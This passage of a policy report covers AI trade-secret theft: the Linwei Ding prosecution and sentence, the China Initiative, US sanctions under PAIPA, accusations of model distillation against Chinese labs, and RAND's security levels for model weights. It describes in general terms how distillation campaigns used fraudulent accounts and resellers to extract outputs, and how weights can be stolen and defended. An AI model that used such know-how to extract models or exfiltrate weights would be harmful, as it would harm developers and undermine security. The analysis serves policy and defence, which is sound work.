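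Prosecutors tried to close the gap by pointing to Ding's downloads in December 2023, when his interest in government partners was well documented. The judge did not accept that moving files to another device was a new theft. At an earlier hearing, covered in Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*, he said that Ding had already stolen the secrets when he uploaded them, and that prosecutors had never asked the jury to treat the downloads as theft. Ding's lawyer said prosecutors could have fixed this with a few sentences at trial.

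On 20 August, Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), there was no sign that any of Ding's colleagues in China worked for the government, or that he meant to hand secrets to anyone who did. Chhabria called Ding's efforts "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in the ruling (quoted in Atkins, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, 2026).

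The same problem could easily arise in other cases. An insider may copy files out of caution or vague ambition and look for a backer months later, so the theft is over by the time a foreign government becomes interested. Prosecutors then have good evidence of both the theft and the link to the state, but no proof that the thief had the state in mind when taking the files. A charge of ordinary theft avoids this problem because intent to help one's own company is enough.

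MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing his conviction, and the Israeli news site Kikar HaShabbat reports in *ארה"ב זועמת* that the Justice Department is appealing the acquittal. Because the judge acquitted Ding after the jury had found him guilty, an appeals court could restore the verdict without a second trial. It would first have to decide that a reasonable jury could have found the intent that the judge found missing.

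### How the loss determined the sentence

On 1 September 2026, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Prosecutors had asked for 70 months, according to Soha's *Ăn trộm 14.000 trang tài liệu mật AI mang về Trung Quốc*, a Vietnamese news report, while the court's probation office had recommended no more than six months. The defence wanted three months of home confinement.

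US federal sentences for theft depend heavily on the loss. The sentencing guidelines, which judges must consider but need not follow, start most thefts at level 6 and add levels as the loss grows. A first offender at level 6 faces zero to six months. A loss of $10 million adds 20 levels, which raises the range to 63 to 78 months. A loss of $600 million raises it to more than 15 years, although each count of trade-secret theft has a maximum of 10 years.

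For a trade secret, the guidelines let a judge consider either what the owner spent to develop the information or how much the theft reduced its value. In Ding's case, those two measures would support very different sentences. Google must have spent a great deal on its chips and supercomputers, but it kept its documents, no rival is known to have used them, and Zhisuan never built a product. A judge may also count the loss a thief intended, even if it never happened.

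Ding's lawyers argued that Google suffered no actual loss and that prosecutors could not show he intended any, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). They quoted the judge's view that Ding seemed incapable of getting his start-up off the ground. The guideline range was zero to six months, which implies that the court put the loss at or near zero when calculating the range.

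Chhabria went above the range because he thought it understated how serious the crime was. According to the Indian newspaper Mint, he called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort" and said a sentence without prison was hard to accept, partly because it would do little to deter others. He also ordered Ding to pay about $189,000 in restitution. This is consistent with a finding of little or no loss, because restitution can cover a victim's expenses in helping an investigation, which the guidelines don't count as loss.

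Reports disagree on the size of the fine. Mint and NDTV Profit, both relying on the San Francisco broadcaster KQED, report $25,000. Soha and *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) report $2,500. The lower figure is more likely, because the sentencing guidelines recommend at most $20,000 for someone whose prison range is zero to six months. Either amount is trivial compared with the profits of a successful AI company.

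Because Ding is not a US citizen, receiving a sentence one day short of a year may matter more to him than the fine. US immigration law treats many theft convictions as aggravated felonies if the sentence is a year or longer, and an aggravated felony makes deportation very hard to avoid. His lawyers said he might be deported anyway and would never again hold a position of trust at a technology company. In October, the State Department also imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and its alleged backers.

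Other engineers have received both shorter and longer sentences. Peter Kisang Kim took secrets from the chip company Broadcom and consulted them while working for a Chinese start-up. He pleaded guilty and got eight months, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Broadcom Engineer Sentenced To Eight Months In Prison*. Chenguang Gong transferred more than 3,600 files and admitted stealing secrets about missile-detection technology. He got 46 months and a $100,000 fine, the department reports.

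These sentences are far below the statutory maximum, so raising the maximum would probably change little. If Congress doubled it to 20 years, a first offender with no provable loss would start at offence level 7 instead of 6, and the guideline range would still be zero to six months. Changing how courts value a secret would have much more effect, as would proof of benefit to a foreign state, which raises the offence to at least level 14, or 15 to 21 months before other adjustments, even with no loss.

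A rule that always used development cost would lengthen sentences, but it would treat a thief who never opened the files the same as one who built a rival product with them. It would also leave the chance of detection unchanged. In the earlier example, an engineer who expected Ding's sentence would lose about $1.25 million if convicted, and so would give up a $1 million gain only if the chance of conviction were at least 80 per cent. A four-year sentence would lower that threshold to 50 per cent, still far above the chance of punishment that Ding could reasonably have expected.

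### The China Initiative

Governments can also try to raise the chance of punishment by investigating more people. The US Justice Department did this between 2018 and 2022 through its China Initiative, which made economic espionage and theft linked to China a priority for federal prosecutors and the FBI. Over time, many of the cases came to involve academics accused of hiding ties to Chinese institutions, often on research grant applications, rather than stealing secrets.

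In 2021, *MIT Technology Review* counted 77 cases against 148 defendants, nearly nine in ten of whom were of Chinese heritage. Only 19 of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, and about a quarter of the defendants had been convicted. Some of the others were in China and could not be arrested, and some cases were still open, so the remaining three-quarters were not all acquitted.

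The academic cases went badly in court, though. Anming Hu, a nanotechnology researcher at the University of Tennessee, was the 12th professor of Chinese origin or descent charged under the initiative and the first to go to trial, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Prosecutors said he had hidden a link to a Beijing university while working on a project for NASA, which may not use federal funds for joint work with China. The judge acquitted him in 2021, finding no evidence that Hu had intended to deceive NASA, as Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu* reports.

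Charges against Chinese companies have a mixed record. Prosecutors accused the state-owned chipmaker Fujian Jinhua and Taiwan's UMC of conspiring to steal secrets from the US company Micron. UMC pleaded guilty to a lesser charge and paid $60 million, but a judge acquitted Fujian Jinhua after a trial without a jury, according to the Daily Journal. In a case that predates the initiative, prosecutors accused the state-owned company Pangang of obtaining a method for making white pigment that belonged to the chemical company DuPont. An American businessman who sold the method received a 15-year sentence in 2014. The Justice Department permanently dropped its charges against Pangang in July 2026, after 15 years, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*.

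Aggressive prosecution also affects people who have stolen nothing. Yu Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Caught in the Crossfire*, surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at US universities between December 2021 and March 2022. About 72 per cent said they did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. The survey reached many respondents through a group that campaigns for Asian American scholars, so the most worried may be overrepresented. Most people who think about leaving also end up staying. But Xie and colleagues also tracked where scientists worked using publication records, and found that departures of Chinese-born scientists from the United States rose after 2018. The pandemic and China's growing research budgets could explain part of that increase.

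Such departures directly harm AI developers. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that in 2022 about 38 per cent of the leading AI researchers at US institutions had earned their first degree in China, slightly more than in the United States. A researcher who leaves for fear of prosecution takes years of experience with them, and can usually use it legally at a new employer. A policy that prevents one theft of documents but drives away several such people could transfer more know-how than it protects.

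Wrongful prosecutions also weaken deterrence, because a would-be thief compares the risk of punishment after stealing with the risk after staying honest. If a thief has a chance *q* of suffering a punishment of severity *P*, and an honest engineer has a chance *r* of suffering the same, the deterrent shrinks from *qP* to (*q* − *r*)*P*. If the thief's chance is 14 per cent and honest engineers believe theirs is 2 per cent, the deterrent loses about a seventh of its force. If a prosecution does $2 million of damage, each honest engineer also faces an expected cost of $40,000, which is a reason to work elsewhere.

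Defenders of the initiative start from the scale of the theft. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2021) criticised the Hu prosecution but agreed that trade-secret theft deserves a strong response. It cited an estimate that intellectual-property theft costs the United States between $225 billion and $600 billion a year, with China as the main culprit. The estimate comes from a private commission, includes counterfeit goods and pirated software, and derives its largest component from an assumed share of national income. Even an accurate estimate of the losses would not show that the initiative reduced them.

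A better argument for the initiative is that some of its cases were against serious thieves. Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who targeted US aviation companies, was arrested in Belgium, where he had travelled to meet an engineer. A US court sentenced him to 20 years in prison, but the United States sent him home in a prisoner exchange in 2024. Xiaorong You, a chemist who stole formulas for coating drink cans, was convicted of economic espionage in 2021 after prosecutors tied her plans to Chinese government funding. An appeal court upheld the verdict but ordered a new sentence because the trial judge had miscalculated the loss she intended to cause.

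The Justice Department ended the China Initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who reviewed it, said that real national security concerns had driven the prosecutors' decisions, but that grouping the cases under one country's name had created a harmful impression of bias. He continued the work on espionage and set a higher standard for charging academics over grant paperwork.

Suspicion of bias continued after the name was dropped. In April 2025, Chhabria said that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have charged Ding if the case had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. He later rejected a claim that prosecutors had improperly kept people of Chinese descent off the jury (Eslinger 2026, *Ex-Google Worker Can't Get AI Secrets Retrial Over Jury Picks*). At trial, a prosecutor told jurors that it was not a crime to start a company in China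 or to want China to succeed. The theft counts required proof only that Ding had taken Google's secrets for his own company's benefit.

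## Sanctioning the companies and states behind a theft

US courts could imprison Linwei Ding because FBI agents reached him the day before his flight to Beijing. His company, Zhisuan, and its backers were in China, where a US court order has no force. A government can still charge such companies with a crime, freeze their money, cut off exports to them, close its market to them, or press their home government to act.

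### Measures against a thief abroad

These measures differ in how much proof they need and how long they take. What the target loses depends mostly on how much it owns, buys or sells in the country that acts against it. The table shows how they work in the United States.

| Measure | What officials must show | Speed | What the target loses | How it can evade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal charges | Probable cause to charge; proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict | Months to charge, often years to arrest | Safe travel to countries that extradite to the US | Stay at home |
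| Financial sanctions | Reason to believe that the target meets the test in the law or order | Immediate once officials decide, which can take years | Property within US reach, dollar payments, dealings with Americans | Work through affiliates, other currencies or cryptocurrency |
| Entity List | Reasonable cause to believe, on specific facts, that the target acts against US security or foreign policy | Weeks or months | US chips, software and equipment, unless officials grant a licence | Buy through subsidiaries or front companies |
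| Market exclusion | For an import ban, that the company more likely than not used stolen secrets and harmed a US industry | About 16 to 18 months | US sales | Redesign or rename the product, or offer it as a download |
| Diplomatic pressure | Nothing formal | Days | Little, unless a threat lies behind it | Deny everything |

US federal courts do not try people who have never appeared before them, so charges against someone abroad may never come to trial, but they still make it risky for that person to travel. Uren (2026) reports in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, a Lawfare column, that Italian authorities arrested Xu Zewei, an alleged Chinese hacker, while he was on holiday in Milan. Italy then extradited him to the United States to face charges over the mass hacking of Microsoft Exchange email servers in 2021.

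The US can impose financial sanctions without arresting anyone. Sanctions freeze the target's assets within US reach and forbid Americans to deal with the target. Foreign banks often stop serving the target too, because they do not want to lose access to dollars. Officials can also sanction a company because of who owns it. The US Treasury sanctioned Shanghai Heiying, a cybersecurity company that had employed hackers backed by the Chinese state, for its ties to its majority owner, who was himself under sanctions.

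Placing a company on the Entity List adds licence requirements for exports to it and limits the exceptions it can use, according to CyberScoop. It does not freeze the company's money or stop Americans from buying its products. Listed companies can try to avoid the restrictions by using subsidiaries. Tom's Hardware's *US expands China trade blacklist, closes subsidiary loopholes* describes 80 additions to the list, including foreign arms of Inspur, a Chinese server maker. Chips can also arrive through third countries. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), reports allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, helped to supply restricted chips to China.

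US import bans could stop a server built from stolen designs, but probably not an AI model that people download. The US International Trade Commission can order customs officers to stop goods made with stolen secrets, and most of its investigations take about 16 to 18 months, according to the National Law Review. But a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the commission's power covers physical goods and not digital transmissions.

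Governments often combine these measures. The Northeast Herald's *US Treasury sanctions China-linked hackers for targeting American critical infrastructure* reports that in 2024 the United States charged seven Chinese hackers, offered a reward for information about them and imposed financial sanctions. It also reports that Britain imposed matching sanctions. When allies also impose sanctions, the target has fewer places to bank or travel.

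### The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act

The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA), which the president signed on 5 January 2023, is the US law that most closely fits these cases. It requires sanctions on any foreign person or company that the president determines has knowingly engaged in, or benefited from, a significant theft of Americans' trade secrets. The theft must also be reasonably likely to result in, or have materially contributed to, a significant threat to US national security, foreign policy, economic health or financial stability.

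According to the King & Spalding law firm note *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026), the law covers the thief, anyone who gave the theft significant financial, material or technological support, anyone acting for those people, and the companies they own or control. Chief executives and board members of the companies involved can also face sanctions.

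Sanctions do not require a court conviction, and the National Law Review notes that the "significant threat" standard gives officials a great deal of discretion. Sanctions become mandatory only when the president decides that a case meets the standard, which helps explain why the law went unused for three years.

For a company, the president must choose at least five of twelve sanctions. They include freezing its property, placing it on the Entity List, banning it from federal contracts, cutting it off from US banks and barring Americans from investing in it. Individuals lose any property within US reach and cannot get a visa.

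The first use came on 24 February 2026, when the State Department sanctioned Operation Zero, its owner Sergey Zelenyuk and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates, Special Technology Services. Operation Zero is a broker in St Petersburg that buys and resells exploits, which are tools for breaking into computers through flaws in software. Peter Williams, a former general manager at a US defence contractor, had sold it eight exploit components for cryptocurrency. The contractor made them only for the US government and selected allies. A court sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison on the same day as the sanctions.

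According to King & Spalding, the State Department thought Zelenyuk had set up the affiliate partly to get around US sanctions on Russian bank accounts. The broker already worked around those sanctions and counts the Russian government among its customers, so it probably had little American business left to lose. The affiliate may suffer more, because banks in the Emirates have more to fear from US penalties than Russian banks do. Williams, whom a court could reach, received by far the clearest punishment.

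On 19 October 2026, the State Department used PAIPA for the second time, and for the first time against Chinese companies. It sanctioned Zhisuan, along with the start-up incubator MiraclePlus and three companies linked to MiraclePlus. Business Standard's *China opposes US sanctions on five firms linked to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that, according to the department, MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan seed capital in return for a stake. The department also said that Ding had boasted of his time at Google and claimed Zhisuan could replicate Google's technology.

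PAIPA does not require an intent to help a foreign government, which prosecutors had failed to prove against Ding. But the department's finding concerned theft on or after 5 January 2023, and Ding had already uploaded nearly half of the documents by then. The case for sanctions therefore must rest on the later uploads or on what Zhisuan gained from them.

Zhisuan never built a product, so the sanctions probably did it little harm. MiraclePlus has more to lose because it invests in many start-ups, some of which may want American investors or customers. The US government gave companies until 19 January 2027 to wind down dealings with some of the sanctioned firms, but allowed no such period for Zhisuan, according to Steptoe's *Weekly Sanctions Update* (2026). Other investors now have a reason to ask where a founder's technology came from, especially if the founder promises to rebuild a former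 employer's systems.

These sanctions came more than two and a half years after Google took the case to the FBI. PAIPA did not require officials to wait for the trial, although waiting gave them a jury's verdict and a public record to rely on. To limit what a company gains from a stolen model, officials will have to impose sanctions before the model goes out of date.

### China's response

China's commerce ministry objected the next day and promised unspecified "necessary measures". It said China's progress in AI came from its own research and investment.

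On 26 October, the ministry published draft rules on protecting Chinese trade secrets that would give it powers resembling PAIPA's. According to Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026), the ministry would first investigate whether a foreign company or other organisation had infringed Chinese trade secrets in a way that endangered, or posed a real threat to, China's sovereignty, security or development interests. It could then bar the organisation from making new investments in China or trading in goods, technology and services related to China. It could also refuse entry to the organisation's staff or revoke their work and residence permits.

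The ministry could ease the measures if the foreign organisation stopped the infringement or paid for the losses. Chinese companies with a genuine need to deal with it could ask for an exemption. Steptoe notes that the ministry could act before any harm occurred. PAIPA also allows sanctions when a threat is only likely, but it requires a theft first.

The comment period closed on 24 November 2026, and the draft has no legal force until the ministry issues a final version. Its effect would depend on how officials interpret broad terms such as "development interests". A US company with factories or large sales in China would have much more to lose than OpenAI or Anthropic, which do not offer their models there. But an American developer that hired engineers from a Chinese laboratory could still be accused under the rules.

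China has also been making it harder to take its own know-how abroad. Since 15 September, it has been able to stop citizens from leaving if they have broken technology-export rules in ways that endanger security. In October it proposed adding 40 technologies, some of them in AI, to its catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. While officials reviewed an American takeover of Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that had moved its headquarters to Singapore, China barred the start-up's founders from leaving the country. It then blocked the deal.

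A government considering sanctions should therefore weigh the harm from likely retaliation, much of which would fall on companies that had nothing to do with the theft.

### The accusations over distillation

Most of the pressure for new sanctions comes from distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs rather than stealing its files. In February 2026, Anthropic said that Chinese laboratories had generated 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Google described a campaign that sent 100,000 queries to its Gemini model. According to Just Security, Microsoft researchers had already seen people they believed had ties to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's service in 2024.

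These figures come from companies that would benefit from restrictions on cheaper rivals. The companies also hold most of the evidence, because only they can see who queried their models.

The White House took up the complaint in April in a memorandum, NSTM-4. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign organisations, mostly in China, of deliberate, industrial-scale distillation campaigns. ASIS International quotes his warning that distillation lets them strip the safeguards from the resulting models. Kratsios promised to share information with developers, help them coordinate, support work on best practices and "explore a range of measures", which he did not specify, to hold offenders accountable.

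US diplomats raised the matter with other governments and sent a formal protest to Beijing. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusations "pure slander". In July, US officials raised it again with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitment. This account comes from a Reuters investigation, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), published in the Khaleej Times.

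The public accusations then became more specific. In July, Kratsios said that Moonshot AI had built a platform to copy Anthropic's Fable model without being detected. On 8 September, the NSA, FBI and CISA published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The agencies named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI.

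Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* reports that the agencies said the six companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since 2024. The companies allegedly spread their requests across developers' own services, cloud providers and resellers that disguise where a request comes from. The agencies thought the Chinese government likely knew about the campaigns. That would be weak grounds for sanctioning the state itself, because knowing about the campaigns is much less serious than ordering or paying for them.

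On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation. They concluded that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The committees recommend penalizing illicit extraction and banning Chinese models from federal systems and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

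Such bans would work poorly as a penalty for distillation. Several of the accused companies give away the weights of their models, so they earn nothing directly when an American downloads one. American users would lose the savings from using these models, including Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's in customer support. The committees themselves note that anyone can adapt a downloaded model, rename it and build it into another product. The bans might still make sense for security reasons, whether or not anyone copied anything.

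### How widespread distillation is

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents, and found that distillation from American models had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. Companies had built software to automate it and hired specialists to prepare the training data.

Some of these projects bear little resemblance to espionage. In November 2024, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. They translated the answers with another OpenAI model to make 10,750 training examples in two languages, then used the examples to improve a model from Alibaba. They published the method and warned that too much distillation could stifle original research.

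In January 2026, eight Chinese government agencies issued a policy package on AI in manufacturing that encouraged distillation, though it did not tell companies to copy American models. Some developers have since asked the industry regulator what separates ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection. Their question suggests that the threat of sanctions has had some effect, but it does not show that they have stopped such collection.

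The Khaleej Times report also says that distillation is not illegal. But American developers restrict it in their contracts, and using false accounts might amount to fraud or computer misuse, depending on the facts. PAIPA is hard to apply to distillation because it requires the theft of a trade secret, and a provider that sells its model's answers to the public will struggle to show that those answers are secret. A developer could argue that millions of answers together reveal something it keeps secret, such as how it trained the model to reason, but courts would need to test that argument.

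Nobody has established how much the accused companies gained from distillation. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design also mattered. A separate Just Security article observes that the scale and persistence of the campaigns show distillation is valuable to the laboratories, but that public evidence does not show how central it is to any one of them.

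### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

Members of Congress have proposed a law written for distillation. Bill Huizenga, a Republican from Michigan, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives as the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283) on 15 April. As introduced, it defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to replicate, develop, train or improve another model, where the querying does any of the following:

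- gets round access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions;
- uses false or unauthorised credentials;
- breaks terms of use that specifically forbid using the model's outputs to train another.

Officials could infer the purpose of the queries from their volume and pattern, from coordination between accounts, or from how closely their timing matched another model's development.

The bill would give the State Department 180 days to work out, with other agencies, who had carried out such attacks. The department would publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" on its website. The president could then freeze the property of the organisations identified, including foreign businesses that knowingly sell accounts to get round location limits. Unlike PAIPA, the bill does not require the president to impose sanctions.

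A committee of officials would also have to vote, within 210 days of the bill becoming law, on whether to add offenders to the Entity List. Read literally, the bill requires a vote only on attacks after the initial assessment. If the assessment took the full 180 days, the required vote would cover about 30 days of conduct and leave out everything Anthropic complained about in February. The committee could still use its existing powers to list the companies for their earlier conduct.

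Supporters see the bill as a complement to chip controls. The advocacy group FDD Action (2026) says the bill would close a loophole China uses to get around those controls by distilling American models instead of training its own.

The main criticism comes from Maldonado (2026), who supports the bill in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* but objects that its definition of an attack relies on terms of service. These are private contracts that vary between companies and change often, so a developer could widen the reach of federal sanctions by editing its own terms. The openly published project in Shanghai might count as an attack if OpenAI's terms forbade that use of its answers. So might similar work at a French or South Korean university, because any foreign organisation that carries out an attack becomes an "entity of concern", whatever its country.

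Maldonado would limit the definition to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. She also wants explicit protection for academic research, open-source development and security testing.

Maldonado's other main objection is to the evidence. The public list would probably depend on what developers disclosed about their rivals, and the bill would keep the developers' confidential information off the published list unless they agreed to release it, so a listed company might never learn what it had to disprove. Maldonado proposes publishing a summary of the evidence for each listing, with classified sources left out. That would help deterrence as well as fairness, just as avoiding wrongful prosecutions does.

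The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved H.R. 8283 by 43 votes to 0 after a meeting on 22 April, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*. The bill had not become law by early December. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had by then agreed to attach three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment to the annual defence bill, but H.R. 8283 was not one of them.

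The bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. A member of the new Congress could reintroduce the text as a new bill, which would have to go through committee again. Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress, so Huizenga's party will no longer set the agenda, but the unanimous committee vote suggests that a successor could still find support in both parties.

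A milder proposal may have a similar fate. On 22 October, one Republican and one Democrat introduced the AI Cyber Defense Act, which would have the US standards agency NIST work with industry to define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards for preventing them. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* mentions no sanctions in the bill. An agreed definition would be useful even to people who want penalties, because officials cannot fairly punish conduct they have not clearly defined.

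### Whether to sanction the laboratories

As of early December 2026, the US government does not appear to have put any laboratory on the Entity List for distillation. The Commerce Department listed Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, in January 2025, but for helping to modernise China's military. In April 2026, the House China committee asked for a review of DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and listings would be "on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation.

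The delay is probably due to diplomacy rather than a lack of legal power. Officials can list a company for acting against US security or foreign policy interests without showing that it stole a trade secret, and they have previously listed the chipmaker Fujian Jinhua over alleged theft. An analyst quoted by O'Brien in *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* suggested in April that President Trump might not want to upset President Xi before a planned visit to Beijing. The two leaders were due to meet again in November.

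The listing did not prevent Zhipu from producing a leading open model. In September 2026, about 20 months after the listing, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, NIST identified it as the most capable open model for cyber tasks so far. The listing may still have slowed Zhipu down, but nobody can observe what the company would have built with easier access to American chips.

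Uren, writing on Lawfare in May, thought the White House's plans would make some difference but would not stop Chinese distillation. He compared them with the information-sharing and protests that had failed to stop two decades of Chinese intellectual-property theft. He argued that AI matters so much to Chinese laboratories that they would do all they could to overcome any countermeasures. He preferred tighter controls on chips, and pointed out that DeepSeek had delayed its V4 model after failing to train it on Chinese-designed chips.

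Sokhansanj (2026) argued in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that policymakers should find out how much distillation contributes to the threat before they lock in new restrictions.

Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, makes the case for sanctions. His August paper, *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (2026), argued that the government should punish industrial-scale fraud but not distillation itself, and that it already had the legal powers to do so. He returned to the subject in October in AEI's *Trump Should Crack Down on Chinese AI Distillation* (2026). But he accepts that stopping the attacks would slow Chinese progress, not end it, because Chinese laboratories also do serious research of their own. For example, he credits the efficiency of DeepSeek's R1 model mainly to a change in its reinforcement learning.

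Fedasiuk and Uren therefore expect similar results from action against distillation. Uren mainly objects that the White House left out chips. Adding a laboratory to the Entity List looks like a compromise between the two positions because it would restrict the laboratory's access to American chips. But how well this works as a threat depends on whether the laboratory has access that it could lose.

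Suppose distillation is worth $100 million to a laboratory, and a listing would cost it $500 million in lost chips and software. By the deterrence condition, a chance of listing above 20 per cent should be enough to deter the laboratory. If Congress then bars every Chinese company from buying advanced chips, and those chips account for $400 million of the loss, a listing would cost the laboratory only another $100 million. Even if listing were certain, its cost would only equal the gain from distillation.

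The United States is already moving toward tighter limits on chip sales to China. Nvidia has stopped selling the H200, the most advanced chip it could legally ship there, and the bills attached to the defence package would restrict sales further. A shortage of chips also makes distillation more attractive. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation was appealing because the result of one expensive query could be used repeatedly.

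Supporters of chip controls can reply that the controls work even if they don't deter copying. Distillation does not remove the need for advanced chips, so a laboratory without enough of them falls behind even if it keeps copying. But a government that wants laboratories to stop copying has to leave them something they would lose by copying, such as conditional access to some American chips, software or customers.

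## Protecting model weights

If the threat of penalties fails to deter a thief, security has to stop the theft. The security a developer needs depends on who might try to steal its model weights. A locked server room will stop a curious amateur but not a foreign intelligence service. Few companies would pay for defences against an intelligence service if they expected only amateurs.

### Attackers and security levels

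Most discussion of weight security uses a scale that RAND published in 2024. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at AI companies and government specialists, and listed 38 ways to get at a developer's weights, such as cracking passwords, bribing staff and staging armed break-ins. The experts helped estimate how likely each method was to work for each of five classes of attacker. Each level of the scale describes the defences a developer needs against one of those classes, and includes everything in the levels below it.

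| Level | Attackers it can probably stop | Largest operation in that class | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try targets at random | One person, several days, $1,000 | Multifactor login, software updates, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, staff training, outside security reviews |
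| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million | Few people with access, software that makes copying hard, an insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption during use |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, very few trusted suppliers |

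RAND is less confident about SL5 than about the other levels. It says a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop the corresponding class of attackers, but for SL5 it says only that someone could plausibly claim this.

The levels are based on expert judgement, not tests. The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2. They disagreed about the top of the scale, where some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND offers the levels as a guide, not as a standard that a company can pass or fail.

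The number of independent layers of defence rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A criminal gang that could defeat any one layer 30 per cent of the time would get through two layers 9 per cent of the time. A state that could defeat any one layer 70 per cent of the time would get through two layers 49 per cent of the time, but through eight only about 6 per cent of the time. These figures assume that the layers fail independently, which they often don't. One administrator with the right passwords, or one flawed component used throughout a building, could compromise several layers at once.

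Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have since drawn up a set of levels for know-how, parallel to RAND's. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues at the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, began turning RAND's highest level into detailed requirements in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026). This first draft covers only the measures with long lead times.

The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues assumes the same kind of attacker as RAND but protects more than the weights. It also covers research code and the model's inputs and outputs, and aims to prevent sabotage as well as theft. RAND assumed that customers would need to reach most models over the internet, and judged that nobody could yet protect such a model from the most capable states. The draft standard is mainly for a company that uses its best model internally to automate AI research. A model without outside customers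 can run on a network with no outside connection.

### Fewer copies, fewer people, less exposure

A developer cannot guard copies of its weights if it has lost track of those copies. At SL2, staff keep weights on servers and never on laptops. At SL3, the developer stores the weights in a few central locations, and several people, including a senior executive, must approve each new copy.

Lisa Thiergart, who led the draft standard, said in the talk *Security* that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops. She expected developers to confine them increasingly to data centres. A developer that allowed weights to be stored on researchers' devices would not meet SL2, however good its other defences were.

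The number of people with access matters because any of them might steal the weights, or let someone in after a bribe, a threat or a convincing email. If each person had a 0.1 per cent chance of doing so in a given year, a company that gave 1,000 people access would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one incident, compared with about 5 per cent if it gave 50 people access. In RAND's SL3 example, 20 people can copy the weights, 50 can work with them directly on an isolated network, and 100 can run their own programs on them through a restricted channel. Some of its experts wanted to limit access to a few dozen people at most, while others thought such a limit unnecessary or impractical.

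Most staff never need to read the model's weights. They can query the model through software that returns only its answers. Security staff have to check this software carefully, because if it reveals a tiny part of the weights with each request, it can reveal all of them after enough requests. Many popular tools for debugging models and studying how they work read all the weights, so researchers would have to replace these tools or use them only on an isolated network.

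Encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, but a computer has to decrypt them before it can run the model. An intruder who controls the machine may then be able to read them. Confidential computing reduces this risk by decrypting the weights only inside a protected part of the processor, which the machine's operating system and administrators cannot read. Before sending the weights, the developer can require cryptographic proof that the processor is genuine and running approved software.

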